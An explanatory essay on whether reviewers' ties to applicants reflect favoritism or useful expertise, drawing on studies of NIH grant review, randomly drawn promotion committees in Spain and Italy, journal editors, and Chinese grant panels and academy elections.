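Li calls a reviewer and an applicant related if the reviewer cited the applicant's work in the five years before the meeting. Applicants can't easily create this tie, because the reviewer does the citing. NIH rules don't exclude reviewers for having cited an applicant, although they bar co-authors, former advisers and close colleagues from discussing an application or voting on it.

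But reviewers cite good scientists more often, so a tie may just be a sign of quality. Li's solution relies on the difference between two kinds of study section members. An average meeting had 17 "permanent" members, who serve four-year terms, and 13 "temporary" ones, who come when the committee needs them. Permanent members have more influence because they attend every discussion and typically give the first opinion on eight to ten applications per meeting, compared with one or two for temporary members.

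Suppose two reviewers at a meeting have cited Ann's work and two have cited Bob's. Both of the reviewers who cited Ann are permanent members, while Bob was cited by one permanent and one temporary member. The equal number of citing reviewers suggests that Ann and Bob have similar standing in their field, but Ann's reviewers have more influence because permanent members have more say. If applicants like Ann do better than applicants like Bob, the reason should be the influence of the reviewers who cited them. Li compared applicants within the same meeting, using 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005, and adjusted for their publications, earlier grants, degrees and demographics.

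The comparison works only if permanent members have more influence than temporary members but cite similar applicants. Almost 5,000 reviewers served in both roles at different times, and the applicants a reviewer had cited won grants more often when that reviewer was permanent. Permanent and temporary members had similar publication records. Applicants cited by only one reviewer had a median of 15 recent papers and about 440 citations, whether that reviewer was permanent or temporary.

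But reviewers were not assigned at random. An administrator might bring in a temporary member because no permanent member knew a little-known applicant's topic, and an applicant with a tie to that temporary member could then be a weaker scientist than one with a tie to a permanent member. Applicants with ties to two temporary members did have fewer publications than other applicants with ties to two reviewers, but by less than 5% of a standard deviation.

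### Measuring the quality of rejected proposals

R01 applicants have to present so many preliminary results that much of the research is nearly finished when they apply. Rejected applicants tend to publish that research anyway, as Li explained in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased*. Li therefore used a computer program to find papers that each applicant published on the proposal's topic within a year of the review, and measured the proposal's quality by the citations those papers later received.

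The time limit keeps the grant money from affecting the measure of an application's quality. Money typically arrived four to six months after the review, and life science journals take another three months to a year to publish a paper, so the new funds could hardly have paid for anything that appeared within the limit. Li also checked this directly by comparing applications that received the same score at the same meeting. Some were funded and others were not, because institutes have different paylines. The funded ones had no higher measured quality than the unfunded ones.

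The program applies a strict test for whether a paper and an application are on the same topic. In the version of the study Li published in 2017, a paper must share at least four meaningful words with the application's title, which on average contains only about five. For example, Li lists five papers for a 1999 application by John Boothroyd of Stanford University on how the parasite *Toxoplasma* enters and leaves cells. Three of the papers acknowledged the grant, but the program links only one to the application. Only 14% of applications have any citations by this measure. Many good proposals must therefore count as zero, though Li found similar patterns with looser matching rules and other time windows.

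### From a reviewer's bias to a regression

Li's model begins with one reviewer who advises a committee. The committee could get a benefit *U* by spending the money elsewhere, so it wants to fund a proposal only if its expected quality exceeds *U*. The reviewer applies the same threshold to unrelated proposals but gets an extra private benefit *B* if a related one is funded, and so recommends funding related proposals whenever their expected quality exceeds *U − B*.

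The committee knows about this bias but can't see what the reviewer sees. It follows the reviewer's advice as long as the related proposals the reviewer recommends are worth funding on average. If *B* is too large, the committee ignores the advice and funds no related proposals.

To turn this into something measurable, Li assumes that the reviewer sees true quality *Q* plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*w* and *w*. The reviewer multiplies this signal by a constant *λ* to estimate quality. With the subscript 0 for unrelated proposals and 1 for related ones, the chances of funding are

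*unrelated: ½ + Q / (2w₀) − U / (2λ₀w₀)*

*related: ½ + Q / (2w₁) − (U − B) / (2λ₁w₁)*

A reviewer who knows the field makes smaller errors, so *w₁* is less than *w₀* and the chance of funding rises faster with quality. If errors run from −2 to 2 for unrelated proposals and from −1 to 1 for related ones, one more unit of quality adds 25 percentage points to an unrelated proposal's chance of funding and 50 points to a related one's. The private benefit adds *B / (2λ₁w₁)* at every level of quality, which is about 6 points when *B* is 0.1 and *λ₁* is 0.8. These formulas hold only for proposals close enough to the bar that the reviewer's error could lead to either funding or rejection.

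In Li's regression, the term containing *B* is the level effect, and the difference between *1 / (2w₁)* and *1 / (2w₀)* is the slope effect. Li measures relatedness by the number of related permanent members and controls for the total number of related reviewers.

Li can observe citations but not *Q* itself, and proves that the regression still recovers the bias if the measurement error meets three conditions. One is that relatedness must be uncorrelated with true quality once the controls are included, or unmeasured quality will be mistaken for favoritism. Li compares permanent and temporary members to meet this condition.

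Measured quality must also not differ systematically from what the committee wants. If reviewers are good at spotting work in their own specialty that deserves money but attracts few citations, they would seem biased when they were only well informed. Li replies that such reviewers would give less weight to citations when judging related applicants, but the estimates show them giving more.

Finally, the size of the error must not depend on relatedness. Papers funded by the grant and citations due to fame would both violate this condition and lead Li to underestimate the bias. The one-year limit on papers guards against the first problem, and comparing applicants with the same number of ties guards against the second.

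### What the estimates show

In the 2013 draft, each related permanent member was associated with a 3.3-point higher chance of funding, compared with an average chance of 21.4%. The figure fell to 1.5 points after Li adjusted for the applicants' records and to 0.7 points, or 3.1% of the average, among applicants with the same number of ties. Well-connected applicants therefore seem to have an advantage mostly because they are better scientists. But comparing applicants with the same number of ties also removes any influence temporary members have, so 0.7 points is the effect of having a more powerful related reviewer instead of a less powerful one. The effect of having a related reviewer instead of none could be larger.

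The 0.7 points include what good applicants gain from being judged more accurately. The table shows how Li divided the effect in the draft and in the regression of the same form that accompanies the published article.

| Estimate | 2013 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of one more related permanent member | 0.66 points | 0.72 points |
| Level effect (bias) | 0.49 points | 0.68 points |
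| Gain from one standard deviation more quality, if the only related reviewer is temporary | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |
| The same gain, if the only related reviewer is permanent | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |

The level effect is 3.2% of the average chance of funding in the published version and 2.3% in the draft. In the draft, this bias helped an applicant as much as an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation. The response to quality was over 50% stronger with a related permanent member in the draft and more than twice as strong in the published version. The gains from quality differ between the two versions partly because the draft counted a paper as related if it shared a single important word with the application, which gave a much wider range of citation counts.

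The published version also divides applications into quarters by quality, after accounting for the applicants' records. When Li measured quality by papers from the year before the review, which the grant could not have affected, one more related permanent member added 1.9 points to the chances of applications in the top quarter. The effects in the other three quarters were too small to distinguish from zero. Better information alone should have hurt the weakest applications, but their chances did not clearly fall, which is consistent with favoritism offsetting the closer scrutiny.

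Li also compared applications by the same scientist at meetings with different numbers of related reviewers. In the published version, each additional reviewer of either kind raised the chance of funding by 0.6 points overall, and by 0.4 points even for applications in the lowest quarter by quality. This result looks more like favoritism than the main comparison's does. But this comparison can't rule out that scientists get cited more widely at the same time as their proposals improve, which would raise their chance of funding without any favoritism.

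The evidence for better information also has a weak point. An application's score almost entirely determines whether it gets funded, so a reviewer's knowledge should affect scores. In both versions, scores responded more to quality when a permanent member was related, but the difference was not statistically significant. Li suggests that reviewers pay more attention to quality, and exercise more bias, when an application is close to the payline. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because the NIH destroys records of individual votes after each meeting.

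### If committees ignored these ties

To test whether reviewers' knowledge outweighs their bias, Li simulated committees that treated applicants with ties to permanent members as if they had none. She removed both the level and slope effects from each application's chances, ranked the applications again and selected the same number for funding at each meeting. About 1,250 of the 24,404 grants went to different applicants.

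In the published version, the new set of projects has 3.1% fewer citations, 2.7% fewer papers and 3.1% fewer papers in the top 1% by citations. The draft also gave losses of 2 to 3%. The committees would have stopped doing favors, but they would have lost more by judging less accurately than they gained. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) concludes cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, which to economists means that the benefits are at least as large.

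A rule that sent related reviewers out of the room might have a larger effect than the simulated change, which leaves the temporary members' influence in place. The effect might be smaller if the remaining reviewers read more carefully. Ideally the NIH would keep the knowledge and remove only the bias, but reviewers convey both in the same advice. Li called this "a much harder problem" in an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

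Committees also differed from one another by more than these ties can explain. In the draft, an application one standard deviation better than another had a 6.3% higher chance of winning at the median committee and a 13.3% higher chance at a committee at the 75th percentile. Without the ties, the 6.3% would have been 4.7%. At between a quarter and a third of committees, better applications were less likely to win. Li suggests that some of these committees may have had other goals, such as supporting new investigators.

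### Citations and outsiders

The case for related reviewers depends on citations being a good measure of research quality. Most scientists who cite a paper work in the specialty that produced it, as do the related reviewers. If members of a specialty overrate some fashionable problem, they will recommend proposals on it and later cite the results. Their recommendations would then predict citations well, and this would appear as expertise in Li's regression, even if the research did little for medicine. Comparing applicants with equally many ties doesn't solve this, because it only adjusts for the applicant's fame.

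Patents offer a partly independent check on reviewers' scores. Li (2015), in *How Effective is Peer Review?*, presented results for more than 128,000 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation better predicted 16% more citations and 15% more patents that built on the research. Reviewers can therefore recognize something that inventors also find useful, but these results concern reviewers in general and don't show whether related reviewers predict patents better than others do.

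The simulation also counts only the applications that scientists submitted, so the 3% figure leaves out research that people might have done if they hadn't been discouraged from entering the field. In the American Economic Association interview, Li compared a biased field to an "old boys club" and described a student from a minority group or a rural college who looks at it and decides to do something else.

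New investigators may gain less from related reviewers than established ones do. In the published version, Li could not tell whether ties to permanent members helped new investigators at all. One possible reason is that young scientists usually publish with a senior colleague, so a reviewer who cites their papers may know only the colleague's work. Applicants with unusual topics face a similar problem. *Trust, transparency, and disciplinary alignment in research funding evaluations*, a study of a Norwegian competition for AI research centers in 2024 and 2025, cites earlier research in which committees gave lower ratings to topics outside their core expertise.

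### Experts who give lower scores

Reviewers don't always favor their own specialty. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, analyzed 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications by 1,044 reviewers, who rated their own expertise in each topic. Reviewers who considered themselves more expert judged applications more harshly. An earlier experiment that hid the applicants' names found the same, so dislike of particular rivals can't be the whole explanation.

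Better information isn't a simple explanation either, since an expert who only judged more accurately would score good proposals higher and bad ones lower. Gallo and colleagues suggest that experts may pick up different information from an application, for example more about its weaknesses than its strengths.

Part of the conflict with Li's results may come from how each study defines closeness. Gallo and colleagues measured how well reviewers knew the topic. Li counted reviewers as related if they had cited the applicant, which scientists usually do when they find a person's work useful. An expert who thinks little of the applicant, or who belongs to a rival school, could therefore count as close in Gallo and colleagues' data and as unrelated in Li's. Gallo and colleagues also found that the seniority of reviewers and applicants could change the pattern, which they take as a possible sign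 of social networks.

Self-interest can raise or lower reviewers' scores. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, a study of research evaluation, points out that reviewers may go easy on research close to their own because attention to the area brings it money and prestige. But they may also compete for the same money. *Community review* examined an open-science funding program in which the 65% of reviewers who had their own projects in the competition gave significantly lower scores than the others. Scores rose slightly with the reviewer's expertise, the opposite of what Gallo and colleagues found.

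Some reviewers are unsure whether they should use what they know about an applicant. In interviews for *Peer reviewers' dilemmas*, a study of grants in the medical humanities and social sciences, one reviewer worried that rating an acquaintance higher than the application justified would be unfair to the next applicant, a stranger. Another thought it best to tell the funder about knowing the applicant and then say that the applicant was very good. The second approach gives the funder soft information and lets it decide how far to trust that information.

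### Journal editors and closer ties

Journal editors make similar choices, and researchers can track how often the papers they accept are cited. In 1994 the economists David Laband and Michael Piette found that papers by authors with ties to the editor were cited more on average than other papers. Editors sometimes published weak papers by colleagues and former students, but on balance their contacts helped them find important work.

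Jonathan Brogaard, Joseph Engelberg and Christopher Parsons found stronger evidence in 2014 by studying changes of editor at economics and finance journals. While a scholar edited a journal, colleagues at the same university published about twice as many papers in it as at other times. These papers, too, were cited more than others.

Both results are evidence against the idea that editors only do favors for colleagues, but they are consistent with editors doing favors and also knowing more about colleagues. The favors would explain the occasional weak papers that Laband and Piette found. Editors may also persuade colleagues to submit good papers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, which would help the journal even if editors judged all submissions the same way.

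In China, grant winners with connections to reviewers did worse than winners without them. Hu and Huang (2022), in *Connections and Scientific Grants*, studied the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which receives more applications than any other funding agency. They counted scientists as connected if a review panel member had worked with them on an earlier grant from the foundation. More than half of these contacts were colleagues.

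Connected scientists won more than twice as many grants in years when their contact sat on a panel. The effect almost disappeared if the contact's panel handled a different field or type of grant, so it doesn't simply reflect the quality of people who know panelists. Scientists also couldn't easily have waited to apply until a contact was on the panel, because applications were due in March and the foundation usually chose the panelists only days before the meetings in July or August.

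After winning, connected scientists published about as many papers as other winners, but 9% fewer as first author, and those papers received 15% fewer citations. Their publications were also weaker before the grant. If reviewers had mainly been using better information about the applicants they knew, the connected winners should have been stronger, so Hu and Huang conclude that favoritism was the main cause. They had no data on rejected applications, so unlike Li, they could not check whether panels also judged their contacts more accurately.

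The difference from the American results may come largely from the kind of tie. Many of the people in Hu and Huang's study were colleagues who had shared a grant, while the NIH excludes co-authors and close colleagues before a meeting begins. Li's finding that knowledge outweighs bias therefore applies to reviewers who know an applicant's research, after the NIH has removed most of those personally close to the applicant.

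## Promotion committees drawn by lottery in Spanish universities

The NIH keeps co-authors and close colleagues out of the discussion of an application, so Li could not observe how they would have judged it. Spain had almost no such restrictions between 2002 and 2006, and professors there often decided on the promotion of their own former students. A lottery chose each committee's members, and Zinovyeva and Bagues used it to measure how much each kind of tie to a member helped a candidate.

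In the 1990s, Spanish universities chose their own professors and gave 93% of tenured posts to internal candidates. The government introduced national exams in 2002 to make promotion depend more on merit. Anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor first had to pass an exam in their discipline and could then apply to a university. The number of passes was limited, with about ten candidates for each pass. Passing was nearly as good as being promoted, because universities often created a post once one of their own candidates had passed.

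After the list of candidates had closed, ministry officials drew seven evaluators from a drum that held one ball for each eligible professor in the discipline. The committee examined the candidates' résumés, heard them present a piece of research and decided by majority vote. Candidates for associate professor also had to give a lecture.

The law required evaluators to withdraw if they were related to a candidate or were well known to be a candidate's friend or enemy. Few professors seem to have thought that this covered their own students. The lottery assigned 832 professors to judge people whose doctoral theses they had supervised, and only 22 withdrew, about the same rate as evaluators in general.

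### How much each tie helped

The 2012 draft of the study covers 31,750 applications to 967 exams. In the exams for full professor, 18% of candidates with their adviser or a co-author on the committee passed, compared with 6% of those with no connection. That gap overstates the effect of the connection, because candidates with more co-authors among the eligible professors tended to have better publication records.

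Zinovyeva and Bagues therefore calculated how many connected evaluators each candidate could expect from the draw. If a discipline has 70 eligible professors and a candidate has written papers with 10 of them, a draw of seven will produce one co-author on average. The actual draw might produce none or two. They then estimated

*chance of promotion = β₀ + β₁ × (actual connections − expected connections)*

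A well-connected candidate expects more acquaintances on the committee than others do, but is no more likely to get more than expected. The difference in the parentheses is due to chance, so *β₁* is the effect of one extra connected evaluator and doesn't include any tendency of good researchers to know more people. Consistent with a random draw, the difference was unrelated to candidates' publications, citations, age or sex.

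| Tie to an evaluator | What it means | Rise in the chance of promotion | Relative to the 11% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser or co-author | Supervised the candidate's thesis or wrote a paper with the candidate | 8.8 points | 78% |
| Colleague | Works at the candidate's university | 4.0 points | 35% |
| Weak tie | Examined the candidate's thesis, sat on a thesis committee with the candidate, or one invited the other onto a student's committee | 2.1 points | 19% |
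| Indirect tie | Shares an adviser, co-author or thesis examiner with the candidate | None | None |

For associate professor candidates, "colleague" means an evaluator from the university where they earned their doctorate, because the data don't include where they worked at the time of the exam.

The first row combines ties to advisers and co-authors. An adviser on the committee raised a candidate's chances by 14 percentage points, more than doubling them, while a co-author raised them by 6.5 points. By comparison, a candidate one standard deviation above average in publications, citations, doctoral students and thesis committees all at once had a 7-point advantage.

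Indirect ties, such as sharing an adviser or a co-author, made no difference. People with these ties probably do similar research, so the result helps to rule out the possibility that evaluators prefer connected candidates simply because they value their own kind of research highly.

### Research before and after promotion

To check whether the evaluators were using better information, Zinovyeva and Bagues compared the research of successful candidates before the exam and in the five years after it. Their quality index combines publications, citations, theses supervised, thesis committees and age, each weighted by how much it counted towards promotion in the field.

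A weak record before the exam doesn't prove favoritism. An evaluator who knows that a candidate has an excellent paper in progress might reasonably promote that person over someone with a longer list of publications. If that is the reason for the promotion, the candidate's later work should be at least as good as that of other successful candidates.

The table gives the difference in quality, in standard deviations, associated with one extra connected evaluator:

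| Tie | Before, all exams | After, all exams | After, associate professors | After, full professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser or co-author | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| Colleague | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Weak tie | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.25 | +0.01 |

Successful candidates with an adviser, co-author or colleague on the committee were less productive than other successful candidates both before and after the exam. The gap before the exam was about the same for associate and full professors. Successful candidates with a weak tie to the committee were more productive than others after the exam, although this estimate is only marginally significant when all exams are pooled. The differences after the exam are clear only among associate professors, and none among full professors is distinguishable from zero.

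The negative results are stronger evidence than the positive one. Connected candidates who do worse probably faced a lower bar, at least in research, but those who do better may still have received some favors, because better information can hide the effect of a lower bar, as in the numerical example of friends and strangers.

The draft's results by type of tie are less consistent than the overall pattern. Candidates who passed with their adviser on the committee had clearly weaker records beforehand (−0.19), but the gap afterwards was smaller and not statistically significant (−0.07). Those who passed with a co-author on the committee showed no gap beforehand and a marginally significant one afterwards (−0.10). Advisers may have recognized some potential that the record did not yet show, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

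The evidence on weak ties was less impressive in the version of the study that Zinovyeva and Bagues published in 2015 than in the draft. They had concluded in the draft that information outweighed bias for these ties, but the published abstract says only that such ties "may improve the efficiency of the selection process," while still concluding that bias dominates for advisers, colleagues and co-authors. Bramoullé and Huremović reanalyzed the published data on 31,243 applications in *Promotion through Connections* (2017). They report that the final version found no detectable difference in later research between successful candidates with and without weak ties. It did find that associate professors who had passed with a weak tie were more likely to become full professors later.

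A later promotion is a poor substitute for later research as a measure of quality, because weak ties also helped candidates for full professor and the same acquaintances may have helped these people again. The draft's index has a similar problem because it counts seats on thesis committees. An evaluator who has just promoted an acquaintance might also invite that person to examine more theses, which would raise the index even if the person's research were no better. The 0.25 standard deviation figure is therefore suggestive at best, particularly since only 7% of candidates for associate professor had a weak tie on their committee.

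### Teaching, collegiality and caution

Advisers and colleagues may have promoted less productive researchers because they knew them to be good at teaching or willing to help others. Zinovyeva and Bagues accept this possibility but doubt that it explains much, because these hidden qualities would have to matter enormously to account for an effect as large as a standard deviation of research quality. In a survey of 1,294 eligible evaluators, respondents rated publications in indexed journals as the most important factor in promotion. This is weak support, since evaluators who promote their friends are unlikely to say so. The exams offer a better check on the role of teaching, because only candidates for associate professor had to give a lecture. If colleagues mainly helped because they knew who taught well, they should have made more difference in those exams, yet a colleague added 4.1 points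 there, only slightly more than the 3.8 points in the exams for full professor.

Collegiality is harder to dismiss, because the exams did not test it and a department has good reason to want it. But a professor who helps a colleague pass is also likely to keep that colleague in the department, so the evaluator also has a private interest in the result.

Another possibility, raised by Bramoullé and Huremović, is that a cautious committee might prefer someone it knows well to a stranger who seems better on average but is a riskier choice. Connected candidates would then publish less after promotion than others, even though the evaluators had no wish to help them. Comparing candidates' later research therefore can't distinguish this caution from favoritism.

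### Is there an optimal distance?

Zinovyeva and Bagues suggest there may be an optimal distance between evaluator and candidate. Someone who has met the candidate at a thesis defense knows more than a stranger and is less biased than an adviser. This middle distance is best only if favoritism declines faster with distance than knowledge does. They recommend keeping advisers and other close contacts off committees while allowing evaluators from outside the candidate's university who know the candidate slightly.

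Bramoullé and Huremović tested the idea without using later research at all. They looked at how closely promotions follow the written record, meaning publications, theses supervised, age and so on. A committee that knows a candidate personally has other things to go on, so its decisions depend less on the record and look more random to a researcher who sees only the record. A favor lowers the bar instead. In the simplest version,

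*chance of promotion = Φ((record + B − bar) / σ)*

where *Φ* turns a score into a probability using the bell curve. *B* is the favor, and is zero for strangers. *σ* is 1 for strangers and larger for candidates about whom the committee has extra information.

Suppose a stranger whose record is one unit below the bar has a 16% chance of promotion, and one whose record is one unit above it has an 84% chance. If the committee had extra information about them and *σ* were 1.25, their chances would be 21% and 79%. The stronger candidate's chance falls because the committee may know something bad that the record doesn't show. If the committee instead favored them by 0.25 units, both chances would rise, to 23% and 89%.

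This is consistent with Li's slope effect, because better information can make decisions follow true quality more closely and the paper record less closely.

Bramoullé and Huremović estimated the two effects in 2017 and again, with a model that lets the record count in more complicated ways, in a 2024 revision. The table shows the effect of having at least one connected evaluator, in percentage points:

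| Exam and version | Chance without a tie | Total rise | From favors | From information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate professor, 2017 | 8.8% | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Associate professor, 2024 | 9.2% | 7.6 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Full professor, 2017 | 6.3% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Full professor, 2024 | 7.4% | 5.1 | 5.5 | −0.4 |

In both versions, favors matter at both ranks, but the information effect is statistically clear only for associate professors. This makes sense, since a candidate for full professor has a long public record, which leaves the committee less to discover. But information accounts for 63% of the advantage of connected candidates for associate professor in the first version and only 37% in the second, so the data apparently can't show which effect is larger.

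The method is also limited by its assumption that at least one item in the record influences neither the size of the favor nor the amount of extra information. If committees favor friends by overlooking a short publication list, publications will seem to matter less for friends, and a researcher using the method can mistake this favoritism for better information.

The 2024 revision separates strong ties from weak ones and counts colleagues as strong ties, along with advisers and co-authors. Among candidates for associate professor, a strong tie adds 5.5 points, half from favors and half from information. A weak tie adds 3.3 points, almost all from information, although neither part is statistically significant on its own. The optimal-distance idea predicts this pattern. Among candidates for full professor, however, a weak tie adds 1.6 points from favors and no detectable information.

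So weak ties can also involve favoritism. Bramoullé and Huremović point out that senior academics have had more time to exchange favors, and a result in the 2012 draft fits this explanation. Among candidates for full professor, having sat on the same thesis committee as an evaluator made almost no difference, but a candidate gained 4.5 points if one of the two had invited the other to examine a student. Invitations can be returned, so whether evaluator and candidate owe each other favors may matter as much as how well they know each other.

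A rule based on distance would also be hard to apply in small disciplines, where candidates have about twice as many weak ties and where advisers and co-authors are more helpful. Zinovyeva and Bagues suggest defining disciplines broadly enough to leave some unconnected evaluators. The lottery alone didn't remove favoritism and mostly made it a matter of luck who benefited. It also gave large departments an advantage, since their candidates could expect 0.65 colleagues on a committee, eight times as many as candidates from small departments.

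### Later evidence from Italy and France

Italy introduced a similar national qualification in 2012, with committees of five drawn at random. In *Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection*, Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2019) studied about 69,000 applications for it. Having an adviser, co-author or colleague on the committee raised a researcher's chance of qualifying by about 4.5 percentage points, or 13%. The relative gain was much larger in Spain, where far fewer candidates passed.

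The Italian committees also published each member's verdict, so Bagues and colleagues could compare evaluators' votes on the same application. An evaluator connected to the candidate was 3.9 percentage points more likely to vote in favor than the others. The real disagreement may have been larger, because the members discussed candidates before voting and 86% of their decisions were unanimous.

These comparisons can't separate favors from information, but Bramoullé and Huremović applied their method to the Italian data too. In their main model, favors account for 3.7 points of a 4.3-point advantage and information for 0.6. In a more flexible model, favors account for practically all of the advantage.

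Italian evaluators may still have known a good deal about their acquaintances. In the main model, evaluators' extra information about the associate professor candidates they know is almost as strong in Italy as in Spain, but it raises those candidates' chances by less than 1 point in Italy and almost 3 in Spain. The likely reason is that about 42% of unconnected Italian candidates qualified. When a typical candidate is close to the threshold, unfavorable information causes about as many people to fail as favorable information helps to pass. In Spain most candidates would have failed anyway, so unfavorable information could do little to lower their chances.

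The Italian study also found that ties give information to candidates. Researchers registered before the draw and could withdraw once they knew who would judge them. Anyone who stayed in and failed had to sit out the next two rounds. Researchers with a connection on the committee were about 3 points less likely to stay in, and the difference was about 6 points among those with the weakest publication records.

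Among researchers who withdrew and tried again the next year before the same committee, those with a connection were 9.6 percentage points more likely to qualify. Connected researchers therefore don't seem to have withdrawn because they feared a hostile evaluator. Bagues and colleagues think they had a better idea of the committee's standards and waited until they were ready. The team also heard anecdotes of evaluators privately telling candidates about their chances.

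Studying only the people who were actually evaluated can mislead researchers. Weak candidates with connections stayed away, so the connected candidates who remained were better than their records suggested. Bagues and colleagues calculate that ignoring this would have inflated the estimated advantage of connections by 29%, even with detailed controls for publications. The Spanish estimates avoid the problem because candidates there applied before the committees were drawn.

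The French evidence is less informative. Pierre-Philippe Combes, Laurent Linnemer and Michael Visser found in 2008 that candidates in a national exam for economics professors did better if the committee included their adviser, a co-author or a colleague. They compared candidates with similar publication records, so the advantage could reflect either favoritism or better information. If French candidates also knew who would judge them before deciding whether to compete, part of the advantage could come from weaker candidates with connections choosing not to compete.

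## Hometown ties in elections to the Chinese academies

Advisers and colleagues usually know a candidate's research, so they may have useful information about the candidate as well as a reason to do favors. Two chemists from the same Chinese city, however, may feel some obligation to each other without knowing much about each other's work. If a hometown tie helps a candidate, favoritism is therefore the more likely reason.

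In *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science*, Fisman, Shi and colleagues (2017) used this idea to study elections to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) from 2001 to 2013. Membership is the highest honor for a Chinese scientist or engineer, and it brings money and power. In Hunan province, an academy fellow's employer must provide a car, a driver and a salary of at least 200,000 RMB (a little over $30,000), more than twice what a full professor usually earns. Election more than doubled a scientist's chance of becoming a dean or university president. Each additional fellow at a university was also associated with about $9.5 million more in government funding a year, although this may be because universities with growing budgets can hire more fellows.

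### How candidates became fellows

Each academy holds an election every two years. During the study period, the CAS could elect up to 60 new fellows and the CAE up to 90, divided among departments for fields such as chemistry or civil engineering. Existing fellows could nominate candidates, and employers could too if the ministry or provincial government above them agreed.

Fisman and colleagues describe two stages of the election. In the first, groups of at least 15 fellows from the candidate's specialty reviewed the applications by mail and wrote assessments. Every fellow in the department received these assessments and voted on every candidate. About 40% of candidates advanced. The second stage was a closed meeting, where three fellows reported on each remaining candidate. The department then voted on a shortlist slightly longer than the number of seats, and a final ballot decided who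 was elected.

A standing committee of 15 to 23 fellows ran each department's election. It assigned applications to reviewers in the first stage and chose the three fellows who reported on each candidate in the second. Its members also had to attend the meeting, which other fellows could skip, so they had more opportunity to sway the vote.

The rules did little to stop fellows from judging people they knew. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国科学院院士增选工作实施细则* (2001), its detailed election rules, required fellows to leave the room while others discussed a close relative, but not while they discussed someone from the same town, university or workplace. A candidate's nominator or coworker could also be one of the two or three fellows assigned to review the candidate, though not the lead reviewer.

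Fisman and colleagues chose to study hometown ties partly because researchers can observe them and partly because they are important in *guanxi*, the Chinese culture of exchanging favors through personal relationships. Migrants within China have long formed hometown associations to help one another. In 2015 the Communist Party banned these associations, saying they made it easier for officials to be corrupt.

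The study counts a candidate as connected if at least one member of the standing committee in the candidate's department came from the same city. The two might never have met, so the measure captures an opportunity for favors, not a friendship. Fisman and colleagues could not find the birthplaces of 766 of the 3,349 candidates, but those candidates had similar ages and publication records to the rest. The analysis covers 4,921 candidacies, including repeat candidacies by the same people, and one in ten was connected.

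### An advantage only in the second stage

Connected candidates won more often, and the whole difference arose in the second stage:

| | Connected | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first stage | 38.8% | 40.6% |
| Won, among those who had passed the first stage | 49.4% | 32.2% |
| Won, among all candidates | 19.6% | 13.7% |

To check whether other differences between the candidates were responsible, Fisman and colleagues estimated

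*W = department-year average + β₁T + β₂N + controls + error*

Here *W* is 1 if the candidate won and 0 otherwise. *T* is 1 if the candidate shared a birthplace with a member of the department's standing committee, and *N* is 1 if the candidate shared one with another fellow in the department. The department-year average means that the regression compares candidates only with others who stood in the same department and year. The controls include age, academic and political rank, and the H-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

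The estimate of *β₁* was 5.3 percentage points, or 39% of the 13.7% success rate among unconnected candidates. Having a paper with at least 100 citations raised the success rate by 6.0 points, so a hometown tie helped almost as much.

Fisman and colleagues adjusted for each city's usual success rate because some cities produce many good scientists, who could fill both the committees and the lists of candidates. The estimate was still 4.8 points. They also looked at 60 occasions when a city gained or lost a place on a standing committee. Candidates' success rate rose from 14.7% to 21.3% in the year their city gained a place, and fell from 18.3% to 12.8% when their city lost its tie to the committee.

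An even stricter comparison uses only changes in the same candidate's ties from one election to another. Its estimate is similar in size but not statistically significant. About half of the candidates stood only once, so this comparison has much less data.

A hometown tie raised the chance of winning by 15.8 percentage points among candidates who had passed the first stage. In the first stage, the estimated effect was slightly negative, and the data rule out a benefit of more than about 4 percentage points. By contrast, a paper with 100 citations raised the chance of passing the first stage by 13 percentage points, but a candidate's H-index did not predict success in the second.

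Fisman and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two rounds to lobbying, which is easier at a meeting than by mail. The academies' rules make this less certain. The CAS rules from the start of the period provide for a department meeting, with discussion and a secret vote, in the first round as well. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's later rules, *中国工程院院士增选工作实施办法* (2014), let a department request review by mail for the first round. If some departments met in both rounds, meeting in person can't fully explain the contrast. A favor may also be more valuable in the second round, which awards a limited number of seats, than in the first, which only narrows the field.

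A meeting is also a good place for a fellow to share real knowledge about a candidate, so the difference between the stages doesn't show whether committee members were doing favors or sharing information.

### Whether committee members knew more

Fisman and colleagues tested the information explanation by looking at other kinds of ties. People who have studied or worked at the same institution should have more chances to learn about each other's abilities than people who merely come from the same city. The table shows how each tie changed a candidate's chance of election:

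| What the candidate shared, and with whom | Change in the chance of election |
|---|---|
| Birthplace, with a standing committee member in the candidate's department | +5.3 points |
| Birthplace, with another fellow in the department | 0.0 points |
| Birthplace, with a standing committee member in another department | +0.4 points |
| Undergraduate college, with a standing committee member in the department | +1.9 points |
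| Employer, with a standing committee member in the department | +2.8 points |

Only the 5.3 points in the top row are clearly different from zero. Candidates got no clear benefit from ties to fellows off the committee or to committees in other departments, so connected candidates probably didn't win because their cities produce good scientists. A tie seems to help only when it is to someone with influence over the vote, but these results don't show whether that person uses the influence to help a friend or to share what they know.

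The results for college and employer ties bear more directly on whether information explains the hometown effect. Fisman and colleagues argue that if soft information did explain it, it would be very surprising for neither tie to help. But the estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter. The effect of an employer tie could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 7, and a gain that large would exceed the hometown effect. A college tie may also carry little information, since the two people could have attended decades apart.

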